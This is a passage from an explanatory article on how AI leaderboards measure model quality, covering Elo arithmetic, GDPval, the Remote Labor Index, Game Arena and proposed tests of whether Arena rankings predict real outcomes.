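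Suppose an agent completes none of 100 projects to a professional standard. A new version completes 3 and gets closer on most of the others, so evaluators prefer its work in 80 of 100 comparisons, which puts it 241 Elo points ahead. If a third version improves by the same amount and completes 6 projects, it will be 482 points above the first. That gap implies 16-to-1 odds that evaluators will prefer its work to the first version's, but a client would still have to reject 94 of its 100 projects.

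A small rating gap can also accompany a large difference in success rates. Suppose evaluators judged only whether each agent had succeeded, and tossed a coin when both had succeeded or both had failed. An agent with a success rate of 41.3% would then lead one with 21% by only about 72 points, if their successes were independent. That gap would matter far more to a client than the 241 points in the first example, because the better agent would deliver about four usable projects in every ten instead of two.

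A leaderboard can give relative scores a fixed point by including the freelancer's work as a competitor. If an agent won whenever its work was judged at least as good as the freelancer's, a 2.5% success rate would put it about 636 points below the freelancer, and a 41.3% rate about 61 points below. Readers could then see how far the best agent was from matching the freelancer, which the gaps between agents don't show.

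### Office work: GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses a similar standard for shorter tasks. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared an AI model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

In GDPval's first results, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert on 47.6% of tasks. The Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of GDPval, and its best agent scored 2.5%. Both compared AI work with that of paid professionals, so most of the difference must come from the tasks. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and usually ended in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects included work such as animation and 3D models. An absolute success rate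 therefore applies only to work similar to the tasks used to measure it.

GDPval's graders know what good work in their field looks like, which most Arena voters don't. But they still express a preference, and nobody files the brief in court or uses the care plan on a ward. Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Presentation may be part of a professional's job, but a blind expert comparison doesn't settle how much it should count.

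Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has turned GDPval into a relative ranking. It gives models access to the web and a command line, then has an AI judge compare their work in pairs. In late April 2026, its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked GPT-5.5 (xhigh) first with 1,777 points, GPT-5.5 (high) second with 1,757 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with 1,753. A 20-point lead implies that the judge would prefer the higher-ranked model's work about 53% of the time. The ranking is cheaper to update than one that needs professionals, but it no longer shows how often a model matches a human expert, and it depends on the AI judge's preferences.

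### Games: a rule decides the winner

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where AI models play each other at games such as chess. The rules of each game determine the winner, without any voting, and a model that keeps proposing illegal moves forfeits. The results are therefore at least as objective as court rulings, and flattery or long answers can't influence them.

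In the opening chess tournament, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Grok 4 had knocked out Gemini 2.5 Pro in the semifinal, although Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked much higher with voters, at 95th on the text board in November 2026 compared with 160th for Grok 4. A short match is weak evidence of which model plays better, so the site's rankings use many games between every pair of models.

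More games make Game Arena's ranking a more reliable measure of chess skill, but most people don't need an AI model to play chess. A model that always beats its rivals at chess may be no better than they are at tax questions. Agent Arena has nearly the opposite weakness. It covers real jobs but depends on users to say whether the work succeeded.

### Whether the rankings predict later outcomes

| Leaderboard | Who or what decides success | Tasks | Shows how often models succeed? |
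|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Arena | Mostly the user, partly an AI judge | Users' own jobs | No, only relative scores |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators comparing the work with a freelancer's | Past freelance projects | Yes |
| GDPval | Professionals judging blind | Office tasks written by experts | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | An AI judge | The same kinds of office tasks | No, only relative scores |
| Game Arena | The rules of the game | Games | Wins only, which depend on the opponents |

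The law firm researchers also tested their ratings on later cases. There seems to be no comparable published test for any of these AI rankings. Arena reports confidence intervals for its agent scores, but these don't show whether the scores forecast anything outside the leaderboard.

Arena could run such a test fairly easily by freezing the index on one date and using it to forecast the same models' approvals in the following month's sessions. The Coding Index averages about 15,400 sessions per model. If every session ended with a clear verdict, that would be enough to detect a difference of just over 1 percentage point in approval rates.

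A stricter test would use results from after the session ends. When someone connects a code repository to Agent Mode, the agent proposes changes there and the user decides whether to merge them. With users' permission, Arena could check whether they merged the code and whether it was still in use three months later without major repairs. Those results would be much closer to a court ruling than a click on "approve" at the end of a session.

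The same data could directly test whether chat votes predict task success. Arena has vote-based ratings for many of the models it randomly assigns to real jobs. It could check how well one month's text ratings forecast the survival of code from the next month's sessions, compared with a forecast that favors the newest model. Repeating the test with only the top ten models would show whether the ratings help with the choice most buyers face.
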